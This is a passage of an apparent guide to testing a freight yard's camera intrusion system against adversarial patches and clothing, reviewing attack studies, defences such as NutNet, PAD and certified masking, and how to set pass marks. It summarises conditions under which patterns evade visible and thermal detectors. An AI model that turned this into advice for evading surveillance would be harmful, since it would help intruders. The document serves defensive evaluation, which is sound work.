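Some newer trackers can hold only a fixed number of tracks. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) filled those slots with false tracks, which raised identity switches more than tenfold in digital and simulated tests. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) caused switches through people's movement alone, without an adversarial pattern. Trials therefore need walk-throughs without the patch in which two people cross paths, or the evaluator may blame the patch for an ordinary tracking error.

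### Two cameras

The yard's owner might expect a second camera to square the odds. If a patch evades each camera in half of all crossings and their errors are independent, it evades both in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In general, if the two cameras miss a share *a* and a share *b* of crossings, and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. Two cameras side by side that run the same detector capture almost the same picture, so ρ could approach 1 and the pair would miss nearly 50%, almost as much as one camera alone.

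The correlation can also be negative. Someone who points a board at one camera turns it away from a camera on the opposite side. If one camera always detected the person when the other failed, the pair would miss no crossing.

How the system combines the cameras matters as much as where they stand:

| How the cameras' misses relate | Missed if either camera can raise the alarm | Missed if both must agree |
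|---|---|---|
| Always together | 50% | 50% |
| Independent | 25% | 75% |
| Never together | 0% | 100% |

To reduce false alarms, an installer may require two cameras to agree before the system raises an alarm. An intruder using a patch can then prevent the alarm by fooling whichever camera is easier to fool.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) tested patches against three cameras placed in a line, 70 cm apart, each feeding its own copy of YOLOv3. The patches, shown on a screen 1 to 2 metres away, were appearing attacks, meant to make the detectors report a person, car or road sign. At least one camera was fooled in 51% of attempts with an existing method, and in 71% with a method that allowed for several viewpoints at once.

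Viewing angle made a large difference. With the existing method, 48% of attempts to imitate a person fooled all three cameras when the patch appeared flat on the screen, but only 3% did when the screen showed the patch on a billboard turned at various angles. *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021) likewise found that showing a patch in views other than the one it was made for significantly affected its success.

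For the yard, cameras on opposite sides of the strip are therefore better than a pair placed close together. *AdvSerial* recommends overlapping cameras with different viewing directions, and its physical tests support this. At 3 metres, its patterns worked against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 from most directions but almost never from a few angles behind the wearer. The paper also recommends steep downward views, beyond 45 degrees. Its simulation supports this less strongly, because the attack succeeded nearly every time up to 60 degrees and still worked in 57% of frames between 80 and 90 degrees.

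The evaluator should log both cameras on every walk-through and count the crossings that both miss. Multiplying the two miss rates would assume that the cameras' misses are independent, which the test is supposed to check.

### Visible and thermal cameras together

A thermal camera is a promising second sensor because ordinary ink barely affects it. According to *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), attacks designed for one kind of sensor do not work well on both. But a large board hides some body heat, so the plain-board control is as necessary for the thermal camera as for the visible one.

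The largest physical trial covered here is Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, which tested clothing intended to defeat both visible-light and thermal cameras. Five volunteers wore the adversarial clothing, ordinary clothes or randomly patterned clothes, indoors and outdoors at different times of day. The researchers filmed them from all sides, at 2 to 15 metres, with a phone and a thermal camera, producing 116 videos and 5,220 pairs of images. They had full access to the detectors and used a confidence threshold of 0.6.

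| Detector | People missed, ordinary clothes | People missed, adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the two images first | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Combines them partway through the model | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Merges two sets of detections | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLO11, visible only | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| YOLO11, thermal only | 11.6% | 64.4% |

The detectors missed 9% to 22% of people wearing the random pattern, about the same as with ordinary clothes, so a busy garment does not explain the result. All three combined detectors did worse than either single-sensor detector. When a system combines two sensors into one decision, an attacker still has only one model to defeat.

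The last two rows describe a system in which either sensor could raise the alarm. Zhu and colleagues report the two rates separately, so both detectors could have missed the person in anywhere from 26% to 61% of image pairs. If their errors were independent, the share would be 39%. These figures are per image, and each sensor has many chances to detect a person during a crossing.

Patterns made for one system did not always work on others. In digital tests, clothing patterns computed on any one of the combined detectors hid at most 1% of people from the separate YOLO11 pair, but the same patterns hid 49% to 92% from the separate pair based on Deformable DETR, a transformer model. Using a separate detector for each sensor therefore does not guarantee protection. A pattern computed on several designs hid 76% to 99% of people from the four systems not used to design it.

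Distance may affect visible-light and thermal cameras differently. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that their clothing evaded both up to 30 metres and within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the visible-light camera began to detect the wearer again, but the thermal camera did not. At the far end of the freight yard, the visible-light camera might therefore detect an intruder whom the thermal camera misses. The paper reports a success rate above 80% in physical tests, though its evidence from real settings is mostly example images. In its digital tests, the visible-light patch hid only 38% to 54% of people.

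Weather can also make an attack on a thermal camera fail. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, note that patterns based on controlled temperature depend on sunlight, wind and the state of the target, and work poorly when these change. They designed their own attack to avoid this weakness, but tested it only in simulation. A thermal camera that detects every walker on one cool night may miss some on another, so the trial should cover nights with different temperatures.

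A second sensor helps most when it has its own detector and viewpoint and can raise an alarm alone. If the thermal camera detects a person and the visible-light camera does not, the system should at least alert the operator. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating such disagreements as a warning sign.

### False people and busy operators

An appearing attack on one sensor becomes more effective when any single sensor can raise the alarm. Even an obvious false alarm takes up the operator's time. Suppose a poster triggers an alarm every 30 seconds and the operator needs 40 seconds to check the video and close each one. After an hour, the operator has dealt with 90 of 120 alarms. An alarm for a real intruder would then be last in the queue and wait 20 minutes, nearly as long as the guard's journey.

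Many control rooms would silence alerts from the poster long before then, which creates a risk of missing real people. In PapMOT's third scene, the tracker gave a pedestrian who walked behind the board the number 1, which was apparently the board's own. If an operator had told the system to ignore that track, it might have ignored the pedestrian too. A test should include someone walking past a silenced false detection.

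There is little evidence on how operators cope with such attacks. Dela Cruz and colleagues' survey, which is about surveillance, has only one sentence on ghost detections distracting operators. The owner therefore has to measure how operators cope on site. The evaluator can mix alarms from walk-throughs with false ones, without telling the operator which are which, and record every decision and how long it took.

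Operators can also reject a real alarm. If the system raises an alarm in 80% of crossings and the operator recognises the intruder in 90% of those, only 72% of crossings lead to a response. A person behind a large coloured board may be harder to recognise in a small, still picture, so the operator should be able to replay the seconds before the alarm.

In a hiding attack, only about one crossing in 20 would happen during the operator's regular look at that view. Even if the operator spotted the person during every one of those crossings, the share of unnoticed intruders would fall only from 92% to about 88% under the strict rule with independent frames.

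### Measures to report

The evaluator should report four measures of the whole system's performance, separately for each patch, its plain control and the clean walk-throughs.

| Measure | Definition | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-alarm rate | Share of walk-throughs that should raise an alarm and do not | Number of walk-throughs, and the result for the worst route |
| Time to first alarm | Time from entering the zone to the first alarm | Middle and slowest times, and the number of crossings with no alarm |
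| Identity switches | Times the tracker gives one person a different number during a crossing | Share of frames in which the tracker followed the person |
| False alarms per day | Alarms with no cause that should trigger one | Hours observed, weather, and whether a pattern was in view |

To measure the missed-alarm rate, the owner has to decide when an alarm is too late. In the freight yard, an alarm raised after the person has reached the trailers should count as missed.

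Time to first alarm measures delay, which the missed-alarm rate can leave out. Under the any-five rule with independent frames, a detector with a 30% chance of detection per frame takes 3.3 seconds on average to reach its fifth detection, against about one second at 95%. The delay hardly matters when the guard is 25 minutes away, but it could matter beside a railway track. The average time is misleading if it leaves out missed crossings. If six crossings raise an alarm after three seconds and four raise none, an average of three seconds covers only the six that raised an alarm.

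A low number of identity switches can mislead in the same way. A patch that hides someone completely causes no switches, because the tracker never assigns that person an identity.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes longer than the walk-throughs. If a system raises no false alarms in three nights, the true rate could still be as high as one a night, at 95% confidence. Thirty nights without a false alarm would lower that limit to one in ten nights. The evaluator can collect this data during the system's ordinary operation, with no one walking the strip.

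## Testing defences, including against an attacker who knows them

If the walk-throughs show that a patch can stop the freight yard's alarms, the owner can move cameras, change the alarm rule or add a separate sensor. The owner can also ask the supplier for software that protects the detector itself. Researchers have published many such defences, and most work well against the patches their designers tried, but many work much less well against other patches. Some also make the detector miss people who carry no patch.

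### How the defences work

Most defences change the image before it reaches the detector, most directly by finding the patch and blanking it out. SAC and NAPGuard each use a second model, trained on pictures of patches, to mark where a patch seems to be. AdYOLO adds "patch" to the classes a YOLO detector can report. PAD needs no training on patches because it uses a general model to divide the picture into objects, then looks for a region that does not fit its surroundings. The software paints the suspicious region black or grey, and the detector has to find the person from the head, arms and legs that remain.

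Other defences look for properties that patches tend to share. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths them. Jedi looks for areas of dense, unpredictable detail, and Zmask looks for unusually strong reactions inside the neural network. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates the picture into fine, medium and coarse detail, and blurs any region where the detail is unusually strong at one of these scales.

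Two defences use generative models, which learn what ordinary pictures look like. DIFFender uses one to find the patch and repaint that part of the scene. NutNet cuts the picture into blocks and passes each one through a small network that can reproduce only ordinary content. If the network reproduces a block badly, the block probably contains part of a patch, so NutNet covers it.

Adversarial training changes the detector rather than the images it receives in use. Engineers add attacks to the training images but keep the correct boxes around people, so the detector learns to find people despite the attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output on a given image.

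### A benchmark of 11 defences

Zheng and colleagues compared nine of these defences using the patches they had computed for 11 undefended detectors, and tested two certified defences separately. The table gives average precision (AP) for people. "Worst AP" is the lowest AP for any pairing of attack and detector.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Worst AP under attack | AP without a patch | Time per image |
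|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.5 s |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.8 s |
| AdYOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.4 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 s |

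The top three defences have nearly the same mean, but they would not suit the yard equally well. PAD is far too slow for live video. At 30 seconds a frame, it would take 25 minutes to process the 50 frames of one crossing, which is as long as the guard takes to arrive. NutNet is fast and has the best worst-case result, but it lowers AP by about 3 points when nobody has a patch. NAPGuard lowers AP by almost nothing on clean images, but it takes half a second per image, which is too slow for a system that analyses five frames per second.

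An average over 11 detectors can also mislead an owner who uses only one detector. On YOLOv7, the newest detector in the benchmark, NutNet slightly lowered AP under attack, from 65.14 to 63.66, and lowered AP on clean pictures from 95.58 to 87.20. NAPGuard raised AP under attack to 77.74. The yard's detector is also a YOLO model, so the YOLOv7 results are more relevant to its owner than the overall ranking.

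Zheng and colleagues also tested an appearing attack, placing a patch that imitates a person in scenes without people. PAD and NutNet removed every false detection. AdYOLO made the results worse on most detectors because it tended to report the patch as a person. Because the scenes contained no real people, a defence that wrongly blanks out people would not have scored any worse on this test.

### Finding the patch and saving the detection

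In the benchmark, NAPGuard was by far the best at locating patches and NutNet was only average, yet the detector missed the fewest people with NutNet. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by the AP for people, not by its accuracy at finding patches, the only measure some earlier papers had used.

The same difference appears when patch size varies. The defences found large patches more easily than small ones, but the detector then found fewer people. Blanking out a large board probably removes too much of the person behind it. A test of a defence should therefore include the largest board in the yard's test matrix, even if the software finds that board every time.

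Nobody should be in the strip at night, so the yard could instead have the patch finder raise an alarm whenever it finds a patch there, without trying to recover the detection of the person. Locating the patch accurately would then matter a great deal. The main risk is false alarms from pictures on the trailers. The owner can measure how often these occur by running the patch finder on recordings of ordinary nights.

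When comparing how a defence handles different patches, an owner should look at the final AP rather than the gain, since a weak patch leaves a defence little to recover. In the benchmark, NAPGuard raised AP by 43 points against T-SEA, a conspicuous type of patch, but by only 8 points against a patch that looks like a dog. The dog patch did much less damage to begin with, and people were about equally easy to detect after the defence, when AP was 79 with T-SEA and 81 with the dog. The smaller gain is therefore not good evidence for the claim, common among researchers, that natural-looking patches get past defences.

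### Patches that the designers did not have

A defence trained on examples of patches may learn only those examples. To test this, Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own collection, leaving out two types of patch, one designed for cloaks and the other for T-shirts. They then measured AP for people carrying the two types that they had left out:

| Defence | Cloak patch, original training | Cloak patch, retrained | T-shirt patch, original training | T-shirt patch, retrained |
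|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 52 | 73 | 50 | 71 |
| SAC | 4 | 71 | 34 | 64 |
| AdYOLO | 18 | 22 | 8 | 38 |

With its original training, SAC was almost useless against the cloak patch, although its mean score in the benchmark was about 61. Training on a wider range of patches helped a great deal, but more data is not always better. When the group retrained NAPGuard on the APRICOT photographs, its results on both types fell by about 9 points.

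Defences that need no training also have weaknesses. In *AdROD*, a 2026 study of detectors for driving, LGS and Jedi were both less effective against patches with a smooth texture.

Testing only with known patches can lead a tester to choose the wrong defence. *The Unseen Adversaries* used ten patches to test software that decides whether a picture contains a patch. When the training and test pictures contained the same patch, features from an older network, VGG16, gave the best results, with accuracy often around 99%. When the test patch was new, features from a vision transformer worked better.

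### Printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light, and the attacks weakened with distance.

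Defences that did well in the digital test generally did well against printed patches too, except for PAD. It found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and blank them out, so several defences that had scored lower than PAD in the digital test scored higher with printed patches.

The 540 photographs include only 18 for each patch, spread over all those distances, angles and light levels. They can reveal a large failure like PAD's, but not a small difference between two defences. Only the photographs at 6 and 9 metres fall within the yard's range of 5 to 40 metres, at its near end. The photographs are also single frames, so they do not show how long a detector with a defence would fail to detect someone walking.

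### When the attacker knows the defence

The main benchmark used patches computed on detectors without defences, so it represents an attacker who does not know about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the tester computes a new patch against the detector and the defence together. This matters because a defence may work only by recognising features that earlier patches happened to have. If a patch without those features can still fool the detector, an attacker who looks for one can get past the defence.

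An attacker can learn about a defence without inside help, because the supplier may advertise it and the research code is often public. But when Zheng and colleagues examined ten defences, they found that the designers of only five had discussed adaptive attacks on their own method.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, ran adaptive attacks on 13 defences, all protecting Faster R-CNN. They used a square patch and two patterns that cover a person's clothes. The patch results come from edited photographs, and the clothing results from computer-generated people in photographed scenes. These are some of the AP figures:

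| Defence | No patch | Patch | First clothing pattern | Second clothing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

NAPGuard had a mean AP of about 86 on Faster R-CNN in the main benchmark, but only 47 here. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the patches differ. The detector did worse with LGS than with no defence. Every image-cleaning defence in the table failed almost completely against clothing. A supplier who has tested a defence only against boards therefore has little basis for saying it also works against clothing.

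Zhang and colleagues tested their blurring defence against attackers who did and did not know about it. AP was 83.75 when the patch was made without knowledge of the defence, and 58.78 when it was designed to defeat it. When they combined blurring with adversarial training, AP was 93.21 and 88.00 respectively. This small drop is good evidence that the combined defence does not depend on secrecy.

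The result of an adaptive attack also depends on the tester's skill. Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the blurring defence alone, which left AP at 71.68, 71.85 and 58.78. If they had tried only the first two, they would have overstated the defence's protection by about 13 points. The attack that lowered AP most against blurring alone lowered it least once they added adversarial training. An evaluator should therefore try several adaptive attacks on each version of the system and report the lowest result.

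In adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues found PAD, DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi relatively robust and SAC easy to bypass. But PAD's structure prevents a tester from calculating how each pixel affects the outcome, so the group had to attack it indirectly. DIFFender's random steps also make an attack harder to compute. The failed attacks on these two defences are encouraging, but they don't prove the defences are safe, because the attacks may have been weak. SAC also did better in tests by Li and colleagues than "easy to bypass" suggests.

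### Training the detector on attacked images

PBCAT, the most successful defence in the last table, is a form of adversarial training. For about half the objects in each training picture, it places a patch at a random position within the object's box. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that affect the detector most. It also adds faint noise over the whole picture. The detector must learn to find the objects despite the patches and the noise.

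The noise was essential. Training with patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 under the adaptive patch attack, about the same as with no defence, and under 2 for both clothing patterns. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8 for the patch attack and to between 19 and 25 for the clothing. Choosing the most influential squares raised these figures further. Li and colleagues think the noise helps because it covers the whole picture, as a garment covers most of a person. They also tried larger training patches, but these hid so much of each object that the detector learned less.

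This training doesn't slow the detector, but the results varied between detectors. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, it raised AP under the patch attack only from 53.9 to 58.0. The group also ran the trained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people in adversarial clothing and reported that it detected the people in most frames, but gave no count.

A more serious problem for the yard's owner is that Li and colleagues did not test YOLO. Zhang and colleagues did, but they used only faint noise in the adversarial training. They had to replace part of YOLOv8 because the original lost too much accuracy when trained this way. Even then, the trained model had an AP of only 66 on photographs without patches, compared with 96 for Faster R-CNN. They give no figure for an ordinary YOLOv8 on the same photographs, but YOLO versions v3 to v7 all scored about 95 in Zheng and colleagues' tests without patches.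 A supplier who offers an adversarially trained YOLO should therefore have to show how well it detects people without patches.

Training also has to keep up with new attacks. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly computed a patch against a YOLOv10 detector and then trained the detector on it. The later detectors were more robust, but they still performed worse with the newest patches than with a plain grey patch. The failure of one patch after retraining is therefore little evidence that the next will fail, and an evaluator needs to compute a new white-box patch for each trained version.

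Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence from tests with real clothing. They tested their defences on videos of three people wearing adversarial clothes indoors and three outdoors. With no defence, AP was 0.23 for one type of clothing and 5.94 for the other. Adversarial training alone raised these to 99 and 100. The clothes targeted the undefended detector, so this is the result to expect against someone who buys a garment online. In digital tests where the attack was adapted to the defence, the same training left AP at only 29 and 40. Adding the blurring defence raised these figures to 70 and 55, which would still leave many frames with a missed person.

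### Certification by masking

Adaptive tests can show that a defence is weak but never that it is safe, because a better attack may exist. Certification avoids this problem by proving that a result holds for every possible patch pattern. The usual method covers each possible patch location in turn and accepts an answer only if the model gives the same one for every covered version of the image.

Consider a model that labels a whole picture either "person" or "empty". The tester divides each picture into four columns and assumes that a patch always fits inside one of them. (Real systems use overlapping masks, so that one mask always covers the whole patch.) The tester takes a clean picture of a person and makes ten versions, four with one column covered and six with two covered. Suppose the model answers "person" for all ten.

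Now an attacker puts a patch in column 2. In the worst case, the model answers "empty" whenever the patch is visible. The system does not know where the patch is, so it covers each column in turn and then tries every possible second column:

| First column covered | Second: 1 | Second: 2 | Second: 3 | Second: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | person | empty | empty |
| 2 | person | person | person | person |
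| 3 | empty | person | empty | empty |
| 4 | empty | person | empty | empty |

Every version in the second row hides the patch, so each is identical to the matching version of the clean picture and must give the same answer, "person". Every other row contains one version that covers the patch and so also gives "person", which means no row can agree on "empty". The system therefore accepts "person", the only unanimous answer. This holds for any pattern on the patch, so it also holds against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

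The proof fails if the patch does not fit inside one column, or if the attacker uses a second patch in another column. It also fails if covering a column hides so much of the person that the model outputs "empty" even when the picture contains no patch. A patch the size of a whole garment causes this last problem, because a mask large enough to cover the garment also covers most of the wearer.

### A certificate for a picture that may already contain a patch

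In that example the tester began with a clean picture, but the operator of a live camera cannot know whether each new picture is clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture in which a patch has already fooled the underlying model. Those methods may still recover the right label, but they cannot guarantee that it is right.

MRCert adds further rounds of covering, with up to four masks at once, to allow for both a patch that may already be in the picture and another that must be considered in the proof. If the masked versions agree in the required way, the system returns a label and certifies that no patch has changed it. The guarantee assumes that the picture has at most one patch, no larger than a stated size.

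Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures, each 224 pixels square. Of the pictures that fooled the undefended model, MRCert gave a correct, certified label for 35.1% with a 16-pixel-wide patch and 24.8% with a 32-pixel-wide patch. PatchCURE, the best earlier masking method, certified none. But with the smaller patch, PatchCURE gave the right label without a certificate for 67.6% of all attacked pictures, compared with 62.4% for MRCert.

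MRCert's accuracy on clean pictures was 81%, about 10 points higher than that of a rival approach that can also certify patched pictures. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. The yard could not install MRCert because it labels whole pictures and does not draw boxes, but a detector with the same kind of guarantee could show the operator which frames to trust.

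### Certified detectors

A detector is harder to certify than a classifier because it returns a list of boxes rather than a single label. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first method with a provable guarantee against hiding attacks. The method runs an ordinary detector alongside a separate model that maps where objects seem to be. Each part of that model uses only a small area of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a limited part of the map. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system issues an alert. The system is guaranteed either to detect a certified object or to issue an alert.

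*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses masking instead. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it covers first one side and then the other, which makes 120 partly covered copies. Wherever a single patch is, some of these copies hide it completely. An ordinary detector examines every copy, and the software merges the resulting boxes. The method works without information about the patch's size or shape, but the tester must assume a size and number of patches to calculate what the system can guarantee.

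The next table gives the share of objects that each method could certify against one patch covering 1% of the picture. Both methods used the same detector. Each method has two columns, one for each of two standard collections of everyday photographs.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 33% | 62% | 14% | 45% |
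| Close to the object | 25% | 50% | 8% | 32% |
| On the object | 12% | 22% | 3% | 18% |

An intruder with a board falls in the bottom row, where the guarantee covers about a fifth of objects at best. It fell to about 5% in a small test with two half-sized patches. The detector may still find an object that has no certificate, so these figures are a minimum level of protection. That minimum would probably be lower in the yard, because people there are small in the picture and a mask that hides the board also hides much of the person.

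Even a certified detection might not trigger the alarm. Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if the final box covers any part of it. If the box covers only an intruder's head, an alarm rule that requires feet inside the zone may not be triggered. The proof also applies to one frame at a time and does not cover the tracker.

DetectorGuard could also produce too many false alerts. It issued them on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean pictures, depending on the detector and the photographs. If the lowest rate held in the yard, one camera's 180,000 frames a night would produce about 2,500 false alerts. ObjectSeeker issues no alerts and lowers AP on clean pictures by about 1 point, but it has to run the detector 121 times for every frame. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image, using eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

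When Zheng and colleagues tested both certified methods against ordinary T-SEA patches, AP was about 69 on YOLOv3 and 71 on Faster R-CNN. NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD all reached between 84 and 88. Certified methods therefore protect less well against the patches an outsider is likely to bring, but they offer a guarantee against unknown ones. That guarantee is still too limited for the yard to rely on against a person carrying a board.

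### Testing a defence at the freight yard

The evaluator should test a defence for everyday problems before running resource-intensive attacks. At each step, the evaluator should compare the system's performance with the defence on and off.

| Step | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean performance | Walk-throughs without a patch, on every route | Missed alarms |
| 2. False alarms | Several weeks of ordinary nights, with trailers parked in different places | False alarms per day; frames in which the defence changed the picture |
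| 3. Known patches | The boards and garments from the camera trials, with their plain controls | Missed alarms for each item |
| 4. Unseen patches | Types of patch that the supplier did not use in development, including a large board and a garment | Missed alarms for each item |
| 5. Adaptive attack | Several new patches computed against the detector and the defence together, first on screen and then in print | The worst result, with the number of attacks tried |
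| 6. Speed | All cameras at once, on the equipment the site will use | Frames analysed per second; delay before the alarm |

If the supplier can replay stored video through the software, the evaluator can run the first four steps on the same recordings with the defence on and off. Any difference in the results then comes from the defence and not from the walker or the weather. The recordings must be of the same quality as the live images.

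Performance without patches comes first because the defence runs every night, and a patch attack may never happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defence cuts the missed-alarm rate for people with patches from 60% to 20%, but raises it for everyone else from 2% to 6%. If a share *q* of intruders carry a patch, the system misses 2 + 58*q* per cent of all intruders without the defence and 6 + 14*q* per cent with it. These are equal when *q* is 1/11, so the defence helps only if more than one intruder in 11 carries a patch. That seems very unlikely, since no burglary using a patch is known.

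The owner can avoid much of this loss by running the detector on both the original picture and the defended one, and raising the alarm if either run detects a person. The system then still detects anyone it would have detected without the defence. Running it twice takes more computing and probably causes more false alarms, since a false detection in either version can trigger one.

The fifth step needs access to both the detector and the defence, so, like the white-box patches, it depends on the supplier's help. Without that access, the report should describe the defence as tested only against attackers who do not know about it.

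An owner can reject a method as slow as PAD from its published running time, but can run the final speed test only once the settings are fixed. On one graphics card, Zhang and colleagues' detector took 22.5 milliseconds per image without a defence and 56.8 with the full version of their blurring method. At five frames per second per camera, that card could serve eight cameras without the defence but only three with it.

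If the owner doesn't buy more equipment, the system may have to skip frames, which can cancel the defence's benefit. Suppose a defence takes half a second per frame, so the yard's detector analyses 20 frames in a ten-second crossing instead of 50. If each frame independently has a 30% chance of detection, the rule that needs any five detections would raise an alarm in 76% of crossings, down from over 99.9%. The defence would have to double the chance of detection, to about 60% per frame, to restore the alarm rate that the yard had without it.

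## Setting a pass mark, reporting the result and testing again

The target in the freight yard's threat description was an alarm on nearly every crossing. The owner was to set the exact figure before the trials, because an owner who has already seen the results will be tempted to choose a figure that the system meets.

### Working out an acceptable missed-alarm rate

A pass mark is the highest missed-alarm rate that the owner will accept. One way to set it is to work back from the harm. If the owner expects *n* break-in attempts a year, each missed alarm costs *D* on average, and the owner will tolerate an expected loss of *T* a year, the highest acceptable rate is

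$$m = \frac{T}{nD}$$

*D* covers only the loss that an alarm would have prevented. The yard's guard takes 25 minutes to arrive, so some thieves would get away even after an alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft costs €300,000 and an alarm prevents one in three, so *D* is €100,000. With one attempt every two years and a tolerated loss of €2,500 a year, the limit for people without a patch is 5%.

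The limit for people with a patch is harder to set because no known burglary has involved one. An owner who assumed *n* was almost zero could justify almost any miss rate, but *n* depends partly on that rate, because thieves would probably try patches more often if they heard that one worked. The yard's owner assumes one attempt with a patch every four years, which gives a limit of 10%.

The system's ordinary failure rate also restricts how strict the pass mark can be. If the system misses 8% of people who carry nothing, it is unlikely to miss only 5% of people with a patch, and the owner should fix ordinary detection first. The yard therefore needs both limits.

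Where a miss could kill someone, as on a railway track, the owner should demand the lowest miss rate that a trial can realistically demonstrate, rather than base the pass mark on a financial calculation. The owner should also not rely on cameras alone.

### Comparing the results with the pass mark

If the system misses 2 of 72 people with a patch, the observed rate is 2.8%, but the true rate could be as high as 8.5% at 95% confidence. The owner should compare the 8.5% with the pass mark, since an intruder faces the true rate and not the one from a lucky trial. A result can then lead to one of three decisions:

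- **Pass:** the upper confidence limit is below the pass mark.
- **Fail:** the lower confidence limit is above it.
- **Undecided:** the pass mark lies between the two limits, so the trial was too small to settle the question.

The owner should apply this test to the worst conditions that an intruder could choose or wait for, such as a particular route, darkness or rain. The report can list a once-a-decade blizzard as untested.

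### The freight yard's verdict

The results in this table are invented. In each distance band, four walkers made 72 crossings empty-handed, 72 with the plain grey board, and 72 with the strongest patch computed on a public detector. At two minutes each, the 864 crossings nearly fill three closed nights. A crossing counted as missed if the alarm came after the person reached the trailers. The limits are upper 95% limits, and the pass marks are 5% without a patch and 10% with one.

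| Distance | Clean misses (limit) | Plain-board misses (limit) | Patch misses (limit) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0 (4.1%) | 1 (6.4%) | 13 (27%) | Fail |
| 10–20 m | 0 (4.1%) | 0 (4.1%) | 1 (6.4%) | Pass |
| 20–30 m | 0 (4.1%) | 1 (6.4%) | 0 (4.1%) | Pass |
| 30–40 m | 1 (6.4%) | 2 (8.5%) | 2 (8.5%) | Undecided |
| All 288 crossings | 1 (1.6%) | 4 (3.1%) | 16 (8.3%) | Would pass |

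The yard fails against an informed attacker. Between 5 and 10 metres, the system missed 18% of people with the patch, and the lower limit of about 11% is above the 10% pass mark. An intruder who has visited by day can see where the cameras are and walk close to one. The yard would pass if judged on the bottom row alone, where the system missed 5.6% of people with the patch and the upper limit was 8.3%.

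The plain board helps the owner choose a remedy. In the nearest band, the system missed 13 people with the patch and one with the board. If the pattern made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. Covering the body therefore explains few of the misses, and a camera on the opposite side of the strip is a sensible remedy. If the board had caused as many misses as the patch, any sheet of cardboard would have defeated the system, and the owner would have needed a better detector or a different alarm rule.

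After the camera is added, the evaluator should repeat the test in the nearest band, with some walkers holding the board towards each camera. If either camera can raise the alarm alone, the change should not cause new misses in the other bands, but it could cause more false alarms, which the owner should measure over ordinary nights.

The farthest band is undecided because the system missed one crossing without a patch. Even a good system is likely to have a miss like this. If the true clean miss rate were 0.5% in every band, there would be a 76% chance of at least one miss in the 288 clean crossings. The trial plan should therefore allow for a second round from the start. Here, the second round would be 26 more clean crossings in the farthest band, and the system would have to raise an alarm on all of them. A system with a true miss rate of 5% would still have less than a 5% chance of passing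 that band over both rounds. The chance that the 0.5% system meets the clean limit in all four bands would rise from 24% to 71%. If testers kept adding rounds until the result looked good, the 5% limit on passing a poor system would no longer hold.

If most of the 13 misses involve one walker or one print, the evaluator should find out why before the owner buys a camera.

### What to put in the report

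The report should give a separate verdict for each attacker, because a single overall grade would hide any case that was not tested. The yard's report might read: "The system fails against an informed attacker at 5 to 10 metres. It passes against the two garments tested. It was not tested against an insider, because the supplier did not provide the model."

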